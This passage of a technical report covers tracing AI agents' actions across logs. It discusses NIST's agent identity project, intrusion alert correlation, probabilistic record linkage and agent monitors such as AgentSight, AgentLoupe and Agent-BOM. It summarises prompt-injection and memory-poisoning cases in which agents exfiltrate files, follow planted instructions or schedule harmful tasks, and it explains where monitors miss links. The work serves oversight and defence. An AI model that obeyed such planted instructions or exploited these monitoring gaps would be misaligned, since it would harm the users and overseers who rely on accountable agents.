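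All three columns also leave out agents that Entra has no record of. If an employee runs a coding agent under their own account, Entra has the employee's account but no agent object, so the agent isn't counted in any of the totals.

### NIST's identity project

NIST is considering how to identify agents across products from different vendors. The concept paper by Booth and colleagues proposes a project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence to apply existing identity standards to agents. Access systems could then distinguish agents from people, and logs would link each action to the agent that took it. The project would also link agents to specific users and track the prompts and data that shaped the agents' actions.

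The paper lists several standards the project might use, including OAuth, which MCP already uses to authorise access; SPIFFE, which issues cryptographic identities to running software; and SCIM, which automates creating and removing accounts across systems. The paper asks the public what information an agent's identity needs, whether to tie that identity to particular hardware, software or organisations, and how to connect it to a human who approves an action. It does not choose an identifier or define what counts as one agent.

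The initial project would cover agents inside companies, where administrators have more control, and would exclude external agents from untrusted sources. It might therefore help with the coding agent in the invented case but not with the supplier's agent.

The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST has released a summary of them and, in August 2026, published a post that draws on the same comments. (A different NIST document, by Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, covers the separate consultation on agent security.)

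NIST's August post, *Back to the Future*, argues that each agent needs its own identifier, credentials and permissions, bound to the identity of the user or system operating it. It reports that companies and identity vendors agree. But people commonly share their passwords with agents, and the post warns that agents running locally under a user's account make a central inventory harder to maintain.

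The post also questions the value of frequent requests for human approval. People who receive too many may click "allow" without thinking, just to keep the agent working. An approval in the log would then be poor evidence that the person understood and authorised the action.

The project is still at an early stage. NIST's web page for it, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, lists the status as "Soliciting Comments", and NIST says there that it will now review feedback on a rolling basis. The page uses "SI" because an executive order in September told federal agencies to replace "AI" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). NIST has not yet developed the draft project description, and the programme for Galluzzo's talk in November still called the project "planned". NIST intends to produce a practice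 guide with example systems built in its laboratories from commercially available technology.

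## What alert correlation achieved in network security, and on what conditions

Network security teams had to combine records from incompatible monitors long before companies used AI agents. By about 2000, a large network might have several intrusion detection systems, or sensors, which look for signs of an attack and raise alerts. A network sensor inspects traffic, a host sensor watches activity on one machine, and an application sensor reads the logs of a program such as a web server. A single break-in could set off all three. Researchers developed alert correlation to combine these alerts into a short account of each attack. It cut the number of alerts sharply, but only where the records shared certain facts, mainly network addresses and accurate times.

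### Too many alerts in too many formats

Many alerts were useless even when the sensor was right. *A Comprehensive Approach to Intrusion Detection Alert Correlation* (Valeur, Vigna and colleagues, 2004) gives the example of the Code Red worm attacking a Linux server that runs Apache. The attack is real but can't succeed, because Apache doesn't have the flaw the worm exploits. The paper calls an alert about such an attack a nonrelevant positive, as distinct from a false positive, where no attack took place.

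The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, proposed a common alert format called the Intrusion Detection Message Exchange Format (IDMEF). An IDMEF alert can describe the source and target of an attack by machine, user, process and network service. It also has separate fields for when the sensor detected the activity, created the alert and sent it.

IDMEF mostly specified the format of an alert. Sensor makers could still give the same attack different names, leave fields incomplete or add their own fields. Valeur and colleagues therefore wrote a translation module for each sensor and, where possible, took attack names from CVE, a public list of known vulnerabilities.

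### The 2004 pipeline

Their correlation system has ten components. In the paper's worked example, four sensors raise seven alerts while an attacker scans a Linux web server, breaks in through a flaw in Apache and takes full control of the machine. An unrelated worm attacks the same server during the scan.

**Normalisation and preprocessing.** Normalisation gives the two alerts about the scan the same name. Preprocessing fills in missing times and addresses, so an alert from a host sensor gets the address of the sensor's machine. It also labels each alert by type, such as information gathering or an attempt to gain more privileges. Neither step removes alerts, but later steps depend on both. In one data set, the system found six multistep attacks with the labels and none without them.

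The **fusion** component merges alerts when different sensors detect the same event. The alerts must fall within two seconds of each other and match in every field they share, except the times and the alert and sensor identifiers. In the example, the two scan alerts become one. Fusion removed 28% of alerts from a hacking competition where two sensors observed most of the traffic. It removed few or none from the other data sets, because usually only one sensor had observed the attack.

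The **verification** component uses a vulnerability scanner to check whether the target has the flaw that the attack needs. The worm in the example exploits a flaw in Microsoft's web server software that the target doesn't have, so the system marks that alert as nonrelevant. The researchers tested verification on two honeypots, machines they exposed to the internet to attract attacks. Over ten days the sensor raised about 260,000 alerts, and verification marked 97% of them as unsuccessful attacks. Not all of the remaining 3% succeeded, since the researchers had no test for 89 of the 642 types of attack.

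Thread reconstruction then groups alerts with the same source and target that arrive within 120 seconds. This joins the scan to the break-in, and the attacker's first attempt to take full control to the second. The step cut the number of alerts by 99% in a student exercise full of password guessing and repeated break-in attempts.

**Session reconstruction** links network alerts to host alerts. They are hard to join because a network alert contains addresses and ports, while a host alert contains a process and a user. The researchers built a database of which process was listening on which port. If Apache was listening on port 80, the system could connect a network alert about port 80 with a host alert about Apache. The researchers could collect this information for only one of their seven data sets. The component reduced the number of alerts only slightly, but they valued it because it let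 an administrator follow an attack from the network into the machine.

**Focus recognition** combines the alerts from one machine attacking many others, or many attacking one, into a single alert. It worked well on most of the data sets, which contained large scans or floods of traffic, but it does not apply to the worked example.

**Multistep correlation** looks for sequences that an expert has written in advance, such as a scan, a break-in and an escalation of privileges, with up to 20 minutes between related alerts. It joins the remaining alerts about the attacker into one. In data from a US Air Force research network, this component found no sequences. The scan alerts lacked the addresses of the scanned machines, probably because of an export error.

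**Impact analysis and prioritisation.** Impact analysis uses a list of services and their dependencies to find an attack's wider damage, such as a mail system that fails because the attack disabled a server it needs. This step could not be tested on any of the data sets. Prioritisation ranks the remaining alerts by the importance of the machines involved. The administrator in the example gets one high-priority alert that refers to the six alerts about the attacker.

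### How much the reductions prove

DARPA, the US defence research agency, also tested an early version of the system in an independent trial of five correlation systems. Kemmerer and Vigna (2005), two members of the team, report that it ran in real time and reduced the number of alerts by a factor of roughly 100.

But a reduction rate does not measure accuracy, since a useless system that merged every alert into one would score almost perfectly. None of the seven data sets had an answer key detailed enough to check each component, so Valeur and colleagues inspected the output by hand. They found it consistent with the written descriptions of the attacks, where those existed. Most of the data came from simulations, exercises or the honeypots. The Air Force network was the only production network, and as far as the researchers knew, its data contained no successful attack.

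A later experiment shows how a high reduction rate can come from throwing alerts away. Elshoush and Osman (2012), in *An Improved Framework for Intrusion Alert Correlation*, rearranged the pipeline to discard unimportant alerts early. They tested it on simulated attacks that the MIT Lincoln Laboratory had created for DARPA in 2000. These are the results for one part of the network in one attack:

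| Step | Alerts left |
|---|---|
| Start | 891 |
| Remove incomplete records | 886 |
| Discard low-risk alerts | 188 |
| Merge duplicates and repeated attacks on one target | 92 |
| Group by common attacker or common target | 31 |
| Remove alerts that match nothing else | 6 |
| Look for multistep attacks | 6 |

The number of alerts fell by more than 99%, but almost four-fifths of those removed were dropped for their low risk rating. Another 25 were dropped because they matched nothing else, on the theory that false alerts are more random than real ones. This rule would be dangerous for agents, because an agent that deletes the wrong table may cause only one alert, which the rule would remove.

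### Matching by similarity and matching by cause

Most of the 2004 components need exact matches between fields. Valdes and Skinner had earlier proposed a more flexible method, which compares alerts field by field and calculates an overall similarity. The fields include the sensor, the time, and the source and target addresses and ports, according to *Reducing False Positives In Anomaly Detectors Through Fuzzy Alert Aggregation* (Maggi, Matteucci and Zanero, 2008). A patent with the same title as Valdes and Skinner's paper, *Probabilistic alert correlation*, describes a refined system that rejects a match if a field's similarity falls below a minimum and adjusts the comparison according to which fields are expected to agree.

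Suppose two alerts have the same source (similarity 1), different targets (0) and similar times (0.8). The plain average of these similarities is 0.6. If the alerts come from a scan of many machines, the targets should differ, so the system might give the source a weight of 0.9, the time 0.5 and the target only 0.1. The weighted average is then (0.9 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0) ÷ 1.5, or about 0.87. With a threshold of 0.7, the system would group the alerts only if it used the weighted average.

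Ning and colleagues instead matched alerts by cause. An expert lists the prerequisites and consequences of each type of attack, and the system connects two alerts when the earlier one could have created the conditions for the later one. In Elshoush and Osman's simulated attacks, the intruder finds machines with a vulnerable service, exploits it to break in and installs software to flood another site with traffic. The break-in needs the vulnerable service, and the installation needs the access that the break-in provided, so the system can link the alerts even though they look nothing alike.

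Mirheidari, Arshad and Jalili (2018) point out in *Alert Correlation Algorithms* that similarity methods do not require precise definitions of attacks. Causal methods require a description of every alert's prerequisites and consequences, which someone has to keep up to date. They are also among the most demanding to run, because the system has to check each new alert against all the others in the current time window. But they can recognise a new sequence of known attack steps, which a list of complete attack scenarios would miss.

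Many causal correlation systems assumed that a real attack always triggers several alerts, so they could discard any alert that wasn't connected to others. Valeur and colleagues criticised this assumption and found no experimental evidence for it. False alerts could also be linked to each other, producing a history of an attack that never happened.

Causal matching still depends on identifiers. A break-in on one machine does not explain software appearing on another, so the system needs identifiers showing that the two alerts concern the same machine.

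### Commercial products and the Common Event Expression effort

Commercial SIEMs took over much of this work by running rules across the records they collected. A typical rule might raise an alert when an account has ten failed sign-ins followed by a successful one within five minutes. The rule works only if every system's sign-in records reach the SIEM with the account name in the expected field.

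Vendors developed their own formats to make that easier. ArcSight, a SIEM maker, created the Common Event Format, which AutoRABIT's *Common Event Format (CEF) Data* describes as a text format with a standard header and a list of named values. The format allows user-defined names as well as standard ones, so two products that use it can still label the same fact differently.

MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, coordinated a more ambitious effort called Common Event Expression (CEE). MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* attributes the slow adoption of IDMEF and similar standards to their requirement that everyone use XML, a wordy text format that some administrators did not want to send across their networks. CEE separated the meaning of a record from how it was written and sent. A shared vocabulary would classify "user login", "user logon" and "user authentication"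 as one type of event, and a dictionary would define fields such as times and host names. Each organisation could choose from several ways to encode and send its records.

Companies that would have to use the idea supported it. Cisco, McAfee, Microsoft and HP (which owned ArcSight) took part, and Red Hat led an open-source project to implement it. Splunk's *Common Event Expression* argued that without such standards, vendors would spend their time normalising logs and building connectors instead of developing better analysis.

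MITRE published a beta version of CEE in August 2012 but had stopped all work on it by May 2013. According to MITRE's *News and Events* (2012), the work's government sponsor had changed priorities and ended the funding. MITRE offered the specifications to anyone willing to continue. The notice reports no technical failure, so CEE is better evidence of how hard it is to sustain a shared format than of whether its design would have worked.

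Later security products addressed a different weakness of SIEM rules, which catch only the patterns someone has thought to write down. These products build a profile of normal activity for each user or device and look for departures from it. If an accountant suddenly downloaded source code, they could raise an alert without a rule for that case. But a profile is reliable only if activity is matched to the right user or device. If an employee's coding agent works under the employee's account, its activity becomes part of the employee's profile, and thousands of file reads in an hour may come to look normal.

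### Addresses, host names and clocks

Despite their differences, these methods mostly identify activity by machine and time, and this has changed little in two decades. *A Hierarchical Security Event Correlation Model for Real-Time Threat Detection and Response* (Maosa, Ouazzane and Ghanem, 2024) describes a system that groups raw network events before a sensor decides which ones are suspicious. Each event consists of an ID, source and destination addresses, a port and a time. The system reduced the data by 87% in about 30 seconds but still left nearly 21,000 groups.

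#### Clocks and delays

The 2004 experiments benefited from synchronising the sensors' clocks through the Network Time Protocol. Valeur and colleagues warned that wrong timestamps could cause errors throughout the pipeline, although they observed none in their tests. If reports had to be timestamped within two seconds of each other to be merged, a sensor clock three seconds behind could keep two reports of the same event separate.

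Even with accurate clocks, sensors can detect the same attack at different moments. Maggi and colleagues describe one sensor that raises an alert at the first malicious packet and another that waits until the connection ends. They also criticise fixed cutoffs for matching alerts, because a limit of 2.450 seconds would exclude two alerts 2.451 seconds apart. They propose a closeness score that declines gradually instead. In one illustration, alerts up to 0.4 seconds apart count as fully close, and the score then falls to zero by 0.55 seconds.

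#### Reassigned and shared addresses

An address can stop identifying a machine, commonly because many networks assign addresses to devices for a limited time through the Dynamic Host Configuration Protocol (DHCP). In the invented case, the laptop LT-0417 might have the address 10.20.4.17 at 14:02, and a colleague's laptop might have it the next morning. A search of a week's records for that address would combine the activity of both machines.

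Devices can also share an address at the same time. An office router commonly uses network address translation (NAT), which replaces the private addresses of many devices with one public address. The supplier's logs might therefore show the same sender for every laptop in the company.

Security teams partly repair this with lookup tables. A DHCP server's log shows which device held an address and when, so the SIEM can add the device's host name to each record. The host name lasts longer than the borrowed address, although an administrator can rename a device or give its old name to a new one. A router's translation log can connect a public address and port to a private address at a given moment. The 2004 pipeline's database of ports and processes was also a lookup table, and it went further by connecting network traffic to a particular program.

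These tables help only if the company has kept them for the relevant period and their timestamps agree with those of the other systems. Companies also rarely share them with other organisations, so the supplier could not identify the laptop without asking the company to search its router's log. A DHCP log identifies only a device, which was often enough when the question was which machine an intruder had taken over. It does not show which of four agents on that device sent a message.

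### The invented case under the 2004 rules

The 2004 pipeline would mostly fail to link the three records from the invented case, even if the company added a rule to turn the gateway's log entry into an alert. The leak and the message to the supplier's agent share an address and fall within the two-second window, but fusion would still not merge them because a leak alert and a traffic alert have different names. Thread reconstruction would not link them either, because it requires the same target, and preprocessing would enter the laptop as the target of the leak, while the message went to the supplier.

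The multistep component has a better chance of connecting the leak to the message. One of its standard patterns is island-hopping, in which an intruder breaks into a machine and uses it to attack another, so the target in one alert becomes the source in the next. An engineer could write a similar rule for data that an agent exports on a laptop and then sends elsewhere.

The deletion would remain separate because its record has no network address to match, even though it falls within the 20-minute limit. A rule based on time alone would connect it, but would also connect actions by every other agent active that afternoon.

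Causal matching that looks only for steps that enable later steps would not connect the export of the customer records to the deletion of the table either. The agent already had access to the database, so it could have deleted the table without exporting the records. Both actions followed from the employee's request to tidy the database. Causal matching suits prompt injection better. In Microsoft's example, a coding agent has to read a settings file before it can post the contents to an outside address.

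Some of the old conditions are easy to meet for agents. Companies can synchronise the clocks of their gateways, laptops and databases, as they did with intrusion sensors. They can also build lookup tables, and Entra's sign-in logs already serve as one by connecting a token to an agent identity. Verifying that an action took effect may even be simpler, because a company can check the database to see whether a table has been deleted. But that check doesn't show whether anyone authorised the deletion. This question hardly arose with outside attackers, who had no authority to do anything.

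The harder condition to meet is a shared value that identifies who or what is acting. The attacker in the 2004 example came from an outside address that appeared in several alerts, so the address was a good reason to group them. A company's own agent uses valid credentials and the same address as the employee's browser, so grouping by address also includes ordinary work. A session ID recorded by every tool would be a better key, but the invented records don't have one.

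## How records of the same agent are matched, and where matching fails

If two tools log the same session ID, a simple lookup can join their records. Otherwise, an analyst has to use weaker evidence to judge whether two records belong together, such as whether they involve the same laptop or account, or were logged in the same minute. Statisticians have worked on this problem since the 1950s, mostly to link records about people. Newer monitoring systems for agents reduce the guesswork by following processes and files as an agent works, but their developers have not yet measured how often the links are wrong in ordinary use.

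### Exact matching

Exact matching links records that have the same values in one or more agreed fields. One such method in the UK links a patient's hospital admissions using combinations of NHS number, date of birth, sex and postcode. According to *Challenges in administrative data linkage for research*, exact methods rarely link records from different people, because few people share all those details. They more often miss true matches, since one mistyped or missing value can prevent a link.

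A missing field caused this problem for a financial institution that used agents in its customer identity checks. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) reports that the institution's logs of MCP tool calls were good enough for debugging but did not contain the customer's case number. Auditors who started from a case could not reliably find the document retrievals and policy checks behind the decision. The institution then required every tool call to carry the case number, so developers had to update every tool to accept it and pass it on. After the change, auditors could reconstruct the full chain of calls from the case number alone.

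Records can also be matched on several fields together. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) describes a system that investigates break-ins to decoy cloud storage. The system groups log records that share a source address, access key, account and storage location, and closes a group after 15 minutes without activity. Grouping is necessary because an intruder who lists one storage folder and downloads two files can create eight or more records. The same time limit would split the records of a company's own agent into two groups if the agent waited 20 minutes for a person's approval.

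The system groups records using only fields that the cloud provider fills in. If it also used the client software's self-reported name, an intruder could change that name with every request and split the records of one break-in into many groups. The client name that MCP now recommends sending would be unsafe to match on for the same reason.

Exact matching can also join the wrong records when a system reuses an identifier. Networks reuse addresses, and operating systems reuse the numbers they give to running processes. Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026) had to handle the reuse of process numbers in *Agent-Warden*.

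### Probabilistic matching

Probabilistic matching combines fields that would not identify a session on their own. Fellegi and Sunter published the standard theory in 1969. For each field, their method needs two probabilities:

- m is the chance that two records of the same session agree on the field.
- u is the chance that two records of different sessions agree on it.

The analyst multiplies the odds of a match by m/u if the field agrees and by (1 − m)/(1 − u) if it disagrees. *Probabilistic record linkage* (Sayers, Ben-Shlomo and colleagues, 2015) explains that m mostly reflects data quality, while u reflects coincidence.

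Suppose the company in the invented case wants to know which agent session caused the leak alert. The alert names the device LT-0417 and the user m.osei. The company's session log lists 200 sessions that were active at the time, one of which caused the alert. Before the company compares any fields, the odds that any given session is the right one are 1 to 199.

For the host, m is 0.9 and u is 0.05, so agreement multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.05, or 18. For the account, m is only 0.6, because when an employee delegates a task, one tool may record the employee and another the agent's own account. The account's u is 0.02, so agreement multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.02, or 30. If both agree, the odds become 540 to 199, a probability of about 73%.

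| Host | Account | Multiplier | Wrong sessions expected to fit | Probability of a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | Agrees | 540 | 0.2 | 73% |
| Agrees | Differs | 7.3 | 9.8 | 3.6% |
| Differs | Agrees | 3.2 | 3.8 | 1.6% |
| Differs | Differs | 0.04 | 185 | 0.02% |

If the host agrees but delegation has made the accounts differ, the probability of a match is only about 3.6%. The disagreement is weak evidence against a match, since it multiplies the odds by 0.41. Losing the evidence of matching accounts matters more, because that would have multiplied the odds by 30. Without it, about ten wrong sessions fit the record as well as the right one does.

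Exact matching on both fields would do worse with these records, because it would find the right session only when both fields agreed, which happens 54% of the time (0.9 × 0.6).

Matching should treat a missing value differently from a value that disagrees. If the leak alert had no account, the analyst could leave that field out, and agreement on the host alone would give a match probability of about 8%. Software that treated the blank as a disagreement would give 3.6%. The deletion record has neither a host nor an account, so the probability for every session stays at 1 in 200 on these two fields.

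#### Choosing a threshold

Fellegi and Sunter allowed three decisions about a pair of records: link, possible link and no link. *(Almost) all of entity resolution* explains that the analyst chooses acceptable rates for false matches and false non-matches, and the best procedure meets those rates and labels the fewest pairs as possible links. The 73% session would probably be a possible link, which someone would have to check by hand. Checking by hand is practical for one leak but not for thousands of alerts a day.

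#### Where m and u come from

Analysts can estimate u, the probability that two non-matching records agree on a value, from how common that value is, because almost all possible pairs of records are non-matches. Agreement on a rare value should therefore count for more. In an example from Sayers and colleagues, two small files contain seven people called Smith and three called Sayers, and agreement on "Sayers" counts about three times as much as agreement on "Smith". Similarly, agreement on one employee's laptop is stronger evidence than agreement on a build server that every team's agents use.

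Estimating m is harder because it requires pairs already known to match. Sayers and colleagues describe a hospital study that linked patients by hospital or NHS number and then checked how often their other details disagreed. A company could do this with sessions that share a trace ID. The estimate might be too high for sessions without one, though, since teams that pass on trace IDs probably keep better logs.

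#### Fields that depend on each other

Multiplying the two ratios is valid only if the fields are independent, both among matches and among non-matches. Sayers and colleagues give the example of postcodes and street names, where records that agree on one tend to agree on the other. But they cite a textbook that found the resulting weights "quite accurate".

Hosts and accounts may be a harder case, because many employees use only one laptop. If every wrong session under m.osei's account also ran on LT-0417, about four of the 199 wrong sessions (2%) would agree on both fields, compared with the 0.2 expected under independence. The probability of a match would fall from 73% to about 12%. The company could avoid this error by treating the host and account as one field.

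#### Comparing values that are almost the same

When matching records, medical researchers often give partial credit for similar values. "Steele" and "Steel" differ by one character out of six, so a common measure gives them a similarity of 0.83. Partial credit suits names that people type, but it is dangerous for identifiers that machines issue, because the different laptops LT-0417 and LT-0418 would score 0.86.

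Two records of the same person may also fail to match because one tool records m.osei's login name and another records an internal account number. A shared format does not necessarily fix this. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 studies in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* and concluded that records with the same structure do not always have the same meaning.

#### Limiting the comparisons

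Comparing every record in one file with every record in another soon takes a lot of computation. Two files of 10,000 records each produce 100 million pairs. Researchers therefore divide the files into blocks, for example by region, and compare records only within the same block. Ten equal blocks would reduce the total to 10 million pairs, but records in different blocks could not be matched. If a company divided its agent records by day, it could not link records from before midnight to records from after it, even within the same session.

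### Matching by time

Nearly every record has a time, but matching on time alone links unrelated events when many sessions run at once. Suppose the 200 sessions each produce 0.1 events a second. A monitor that linked a model's response to everything in the next 500 ms would pick up about 10 unrelated events (200 × 0.1 × 0.5). Even a 100 ms window would contain about two.

Matching records by time works better once other evidence has narrowed the candidates. If four agents are running on one laptop, the three that aren't being matched produce an average of only 0.15 events in a 500 ms window.

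*Tracing the Messy Middle* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that reads the transcripts coding agents save on a developer's computer and the log of a gateway that forwards requests to AI models. The tool matches two records if their times are close and their model names and token counts agree. The researchers have not measured how often these matches are wrong, and they say that anyone relying on the matched records would first need to know this.

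Such matching can fail in at least two ways. In their 93-day trial, the transcripts contained 6,775 requests, but the gateway had recorded only 91 of them. The other 98.7% bypassed the gateway because they came from agents that developers had signed into with a subscription. In a separate test of 60 requests, the gateway's records listed one company's model and the transcript listed another's, because the gateway had redirected the requests without notifying the agent. A rule that required the model names to be the same would reject all 60 true matches.

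Missing records would also lower the 73% probability, which was calculated on the assumption that the right session was among the 200 candidates. If there were only an even chance that the company had logged that session, the probability would be about 58%. If the company logged sessions as rarely as that gateway logged requests, it would be below 4%.

### AgentSight

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that links what a model wrote to what then happened on the computer. The monitor uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, checked programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. It reads the agent's exchanges with the model before encryption or after decryption, and records when processes start, open files or connect to the network. Developers do not have to change the agent's code.

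AgentSight connects the two kinds of record using three signals:

- **Process lineage:** It tracks which process started which, and keeps only events from the agent and its descendants.
- **Timing:** It looks for actions within 100 to 500 ms of a model's response.
- **Argument matching:** It checks whether a file name, web address or command in the response also appears in the action.

In the invented case, the model might write a command to create customers_export.csv, and a process started by the coding agent might create that file 200 ms later. All three signals would support a link between the command and the file's creation. Process lineage helps most with the crowding problem because it excludes other employees' agents before AgentSight compares times. But it can't distinguish a lead agent from a sub-agent that runs in the same process.

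After building the trace, AgentSight sends it to a second AI model, which looks for security risks and explains them. Any wrong link in the trace would become part of the evidence for that explanation.

#### Case studies and overhead

Zheng and colleagues tested AgentSight in three case studies. In a security test, a coding agent followed hidden instructions on a web page and sent a sensitive file to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model identified the attack. In another study, an agent kept repeating a failed search call, and the second model identified the loop. In the third, six coding agents worked on the same project. The trace contained 3,153 events after merging and showed that agents sometimes had to wait for files that others had locked.

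These results show that the traces can be useful. Zheng and colleagues also state that the three signals "definitively establish causal relationships", but they do not report a rate of wrong or missed links. As with the intrusion alerts of 2004, a 93% reduction in events does not measure accuracy.

AgentSight made three programming tasks take an average of 2.9% longer, with a range of 0.4% to 4.9%, although the researchers ran each task only three times with the monitor and three times without it.

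#### When the true process is missing

*ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) takes a more cautious approach to the narrower problem of linking a command that an agent requested to the process that ran it. For up to three seconds after the request, ExecWeave searches for processes with a matching program name or arguments. It makes a link only if it finds exactly one candidate, and it labels the link as an inference.

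The researchers tested this rule on artificial records. When two processes fitted the command, ExecWeave made no link, while a version that always chose the nearest process made false links. When the researchers removed the true process and left one similar process, ExecWeave could link the command to the wrong one. A single candidate is therefore good evidence of a match only if the monitor has recorded every process that could fit the command.

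Monitoring tools often miss short-lived processes. ExecWeave's cross-platform version checks which processes are running at regular intervals. In tests with processes lasting about 16 ms, it detected 18 of 30 when it checked every 20 ms and none of 30 when it checked every 500 ms. Monitoring also made the test tasks take between 62% and 409% longer. AgentSight's kernel programs respond to each new process as it starts, so they should miss fewer short-lived processes.

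### Labels that travel with files

AgentSight can't link an agent to later activity if another program uses something the agent left behind. For example, an agent might save a script on Monday that the computer's scheduler runs on Tuesday. AgentSight would miss the link because the scheduler is not a descendant of the agent and the script runs well outside the 500 ms window for matching events.

Agent-Warden addresses this by marking files as well as processes. When a marked process writes a file, the file gets the mark, and any process that later reads the file gets it too. In a test by Cui and colleagues, an agent started a script that wrote a file and renamed it, and an unrelated program then read the file. Agent-Warden reconstructed the expected chain in all 30 runs on each of four combinations of hardware and storage method. Langfuse, a tool that traces events inside an agent's own application,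 did not record what the unrelated program did.

The 120 successful runs all used the same scenario, so they give little evidence of how often false links would occur on a busy computer. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that some false links are likely. When a child process ends, Agent-Warden links its parent to everything that influenced the child, even if the parent never used the child's output. Agent-Warden can also miss true links, because marks on files disappear when the computer restarts or runs short of memory.

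#### AgentLoupe

Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, combine this idea with AgentSight's ability to read exchanges with the model. Their system, which they presented in October 2026, works in these steps:

1. AgentLoupe detects a new prompt to the model and assigns it a label.
2. Processes that the agent starts inherit the label.
3. Files that those processes write, and the network connections they use, also receive it.
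4. If an unrelated process later opens one of those files, it takes on the label as well.

An analyst can then search for the label instead of guessing from times and process trees.

Labels could easily spread too far. If an agent edited a settings file that every program on the computer reads, they could all inherit the label. AgentLoupe therefore starts a new label for each independent prompt and records a cross-reference to the old one. Users can also exclude particular files or make labels expire, but a label that expired after a day would be gone before a weekly task ran.

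Bao and colleagues report two security case studies. In one, an agent set up a harmful task that the computer's scheduler ran after the agent had finished. AgentLoupe used 165 log entries to link the later activity, including a network connection, to the original request. In the other, one session left a harmful instruction in a file, and a later session read the instruction and followed it. AgentLoupe connected the two sessions through that file, using 126 log entries.

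The researchers argue that AgentSight could not have made either connection because it relies on process trees and short time windows. They did not run the two systems side by side on these cases, and they list that comparison as future work. They also have not measured how often AgentLoupe makes false links or misses true ones.

AgentLoupe made three programming tasks take 4.5% to 8.0% longer, averaged over five runs of each. Most of the extra time in two of the tasks came from spreading labels. Compiling software took 7.7% longer with labels. Without them, it took slightly less time than normal, probably by chance. In the same tests, AgentSight made the tasks take 2.9% longer on average, the same as in its own evaluation.

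In the invented case, AgentLoupe could connect the coding agent, the exported file and the message to the supplier's agent, because all three involve the laptop. But the deletion happens on a database server. AgentLoupe could label the laptop's connection to that server, but the label would not appear in the database's log. An analyst would have to match the two by time, or by finding the table name customers_old in both the model's response and the database command. Wong and Chen point out that monitoring one computer also can't show what happens inside a remote MCP server. To link the laptop's records to activity on either server, the company still needs a shared identifier or a probabilistic match.

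### Wrong merges and missed links

A wrong merge joins records from different sessions, while a missed link leaves records from the same session apart. Raising the probability required to accept a link reduces wrong merges but increases missed links. Suppose an analyst has 100 possible links, each with a 73% chance of being correct. Accepting them all would create about 27 wrong merges, and rejecting them all would leave about 73 missed links.

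One wrong merge can affect many records. Suppose a system has correctly grouped 40 events into m.osei's session and 60 into a colleague's. If it then links one of those events to both sessions and merges all connected records, it creates a single session of 100 events. The colleague's instructions could then appear to explain m.osei's deletion. *Analysis of Linked Files* (2024) notes that the original Fellegi-Sunter method considers each pair of records separately and often links several records to one. Such links are correct when many tool calls belong to one session, but wrong when they assign one tool call to two sessions.

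If a link is missed, the company in the invented case might not know who or what requested the deletion. It might investigate the leak, decide that the employee had made a mistake, and leave the coding agent running with access to the database. It might also count the leak and the deletion as two incidents.

The right balance depends on what the company will do with the result. An investigator deciding which logs to preserve can accept many wrong candidates, because keeping extra logs does little harm. A system that automatically disables agents needs much stronger evidence. On accountability, Wong and Chen argue that a false attribution can do more damage than admitting that nobody knows.

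#### Measuring the errors

The most direct way to measure matching errors is to compare the links with a sample whose true matches are known. A company could run test sessions with a known ID in every record, hide the ID from the matching system and count the system's mistakes. Sayers and colleagues also suggest looking for impossible histories, such as a patient recorded as alive, then dead, then alive again. A tool call from a session that had already ended would be the equivalent for agents.

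*Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) tested how well exported agent records could be linked with and without identifiers. It measured this by AUC, the chance that a true pair scores higher than a false one. General similarity gave an AUC of 0.77 to 0.79 across three kinds of task, and a method that used identifiers gave 0.997 or more on the same records. With an AUC of 0.78 and 199 wrong candidates, about 44 of them would on average score higher than the right one.

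Linking also depended on how long the identifiers lasted. It was perfect in all three tasks when pseudonyms covered a whole run, but when they covered only one execution, the AUC in one task fell to 0.5, no better than chance. The study treats successful linking partly as a privacy risk, since an outsider with the exported records could use the same method.

Some evidence may survive when logs are lost. In a test from *Auditable Agents* (2026), an auditor used a registry and signals in the agents' output to identify which agent had written each part. The method attributed 82% to 87% of tokens correctly without identity data or logs. It could not reconstruct which agents had communicated with each other, so it would be more useful for finding out which agent wrote a disputed message than which one deleted a table.

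### What Agent-BOM adds

Even after joining the right records, an investigator has to work out why the agent acted. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a graph for this purpose called Agent-BOM, short for "agent bill of materials". It lists the agent's components, as a software bill of materials does for a program, and also includes what the agent did with them.

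One layer of the graph contains lasting components, such as the model, prompts, tools and long-term memory. Another contains the steps of a run, including inputs, goals, reasoning, decisions, actions and results. Connections show, for example, which decision led to a tool call, what the agent saved to memory and which agent delegated a task to another. Items can also include security details, such as whether their source is trusted and whether the user confirmed an action.

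An audit of the deletion in the invented case would have four stages:

1. **Find the entry point.** The investigator starts at the run_sql call.
2. **Trace backwards.** The graph leads to the agent's decision, the material it had read and m.osei's request to tidy the database.
3. **Trace forwards.** The graph shows that the call succeeded and the table is gone.
4. **Apply a rule.** The investigator checks whether the request or a later confirmation covered the deletion.

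A process tree or matched timestamps could support the middle two stages but not the last, which needs the request and any confirmation.

Li and colleagues built a version of Agent-BOM for OpenClaw, a platform for running agents, and tested it on four attack scenarios that together covered the ten main agent risks listed by OWASP, a software security organisation. In one scenario, an attacker got a harmful instruction into an agent's long-term memory, and the agent later followed it and deleted files. Agent-BOM's graph connected the original input to the deletion through the memory entry. The other scenarios involved a malicious add-on, altered messages between agents, and an agent that falsely claimed authority. The researchers report that Agent-BOM reconstructed the attack in all four scenarios.

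This evidence is encouraging but limited. The researchers reproduced known attacks and wrote the rules for finding them, so they knew what each graph should contain. They tested only attacks, so they could not measure how often an ordinary session would look suspicious. Testing such systems more widely is also difficult at present. Wang and colleagues catalogued 26 benchmarks and datasets in their survey of agent traces and found none that evaluates the complete chain from evidence to action.

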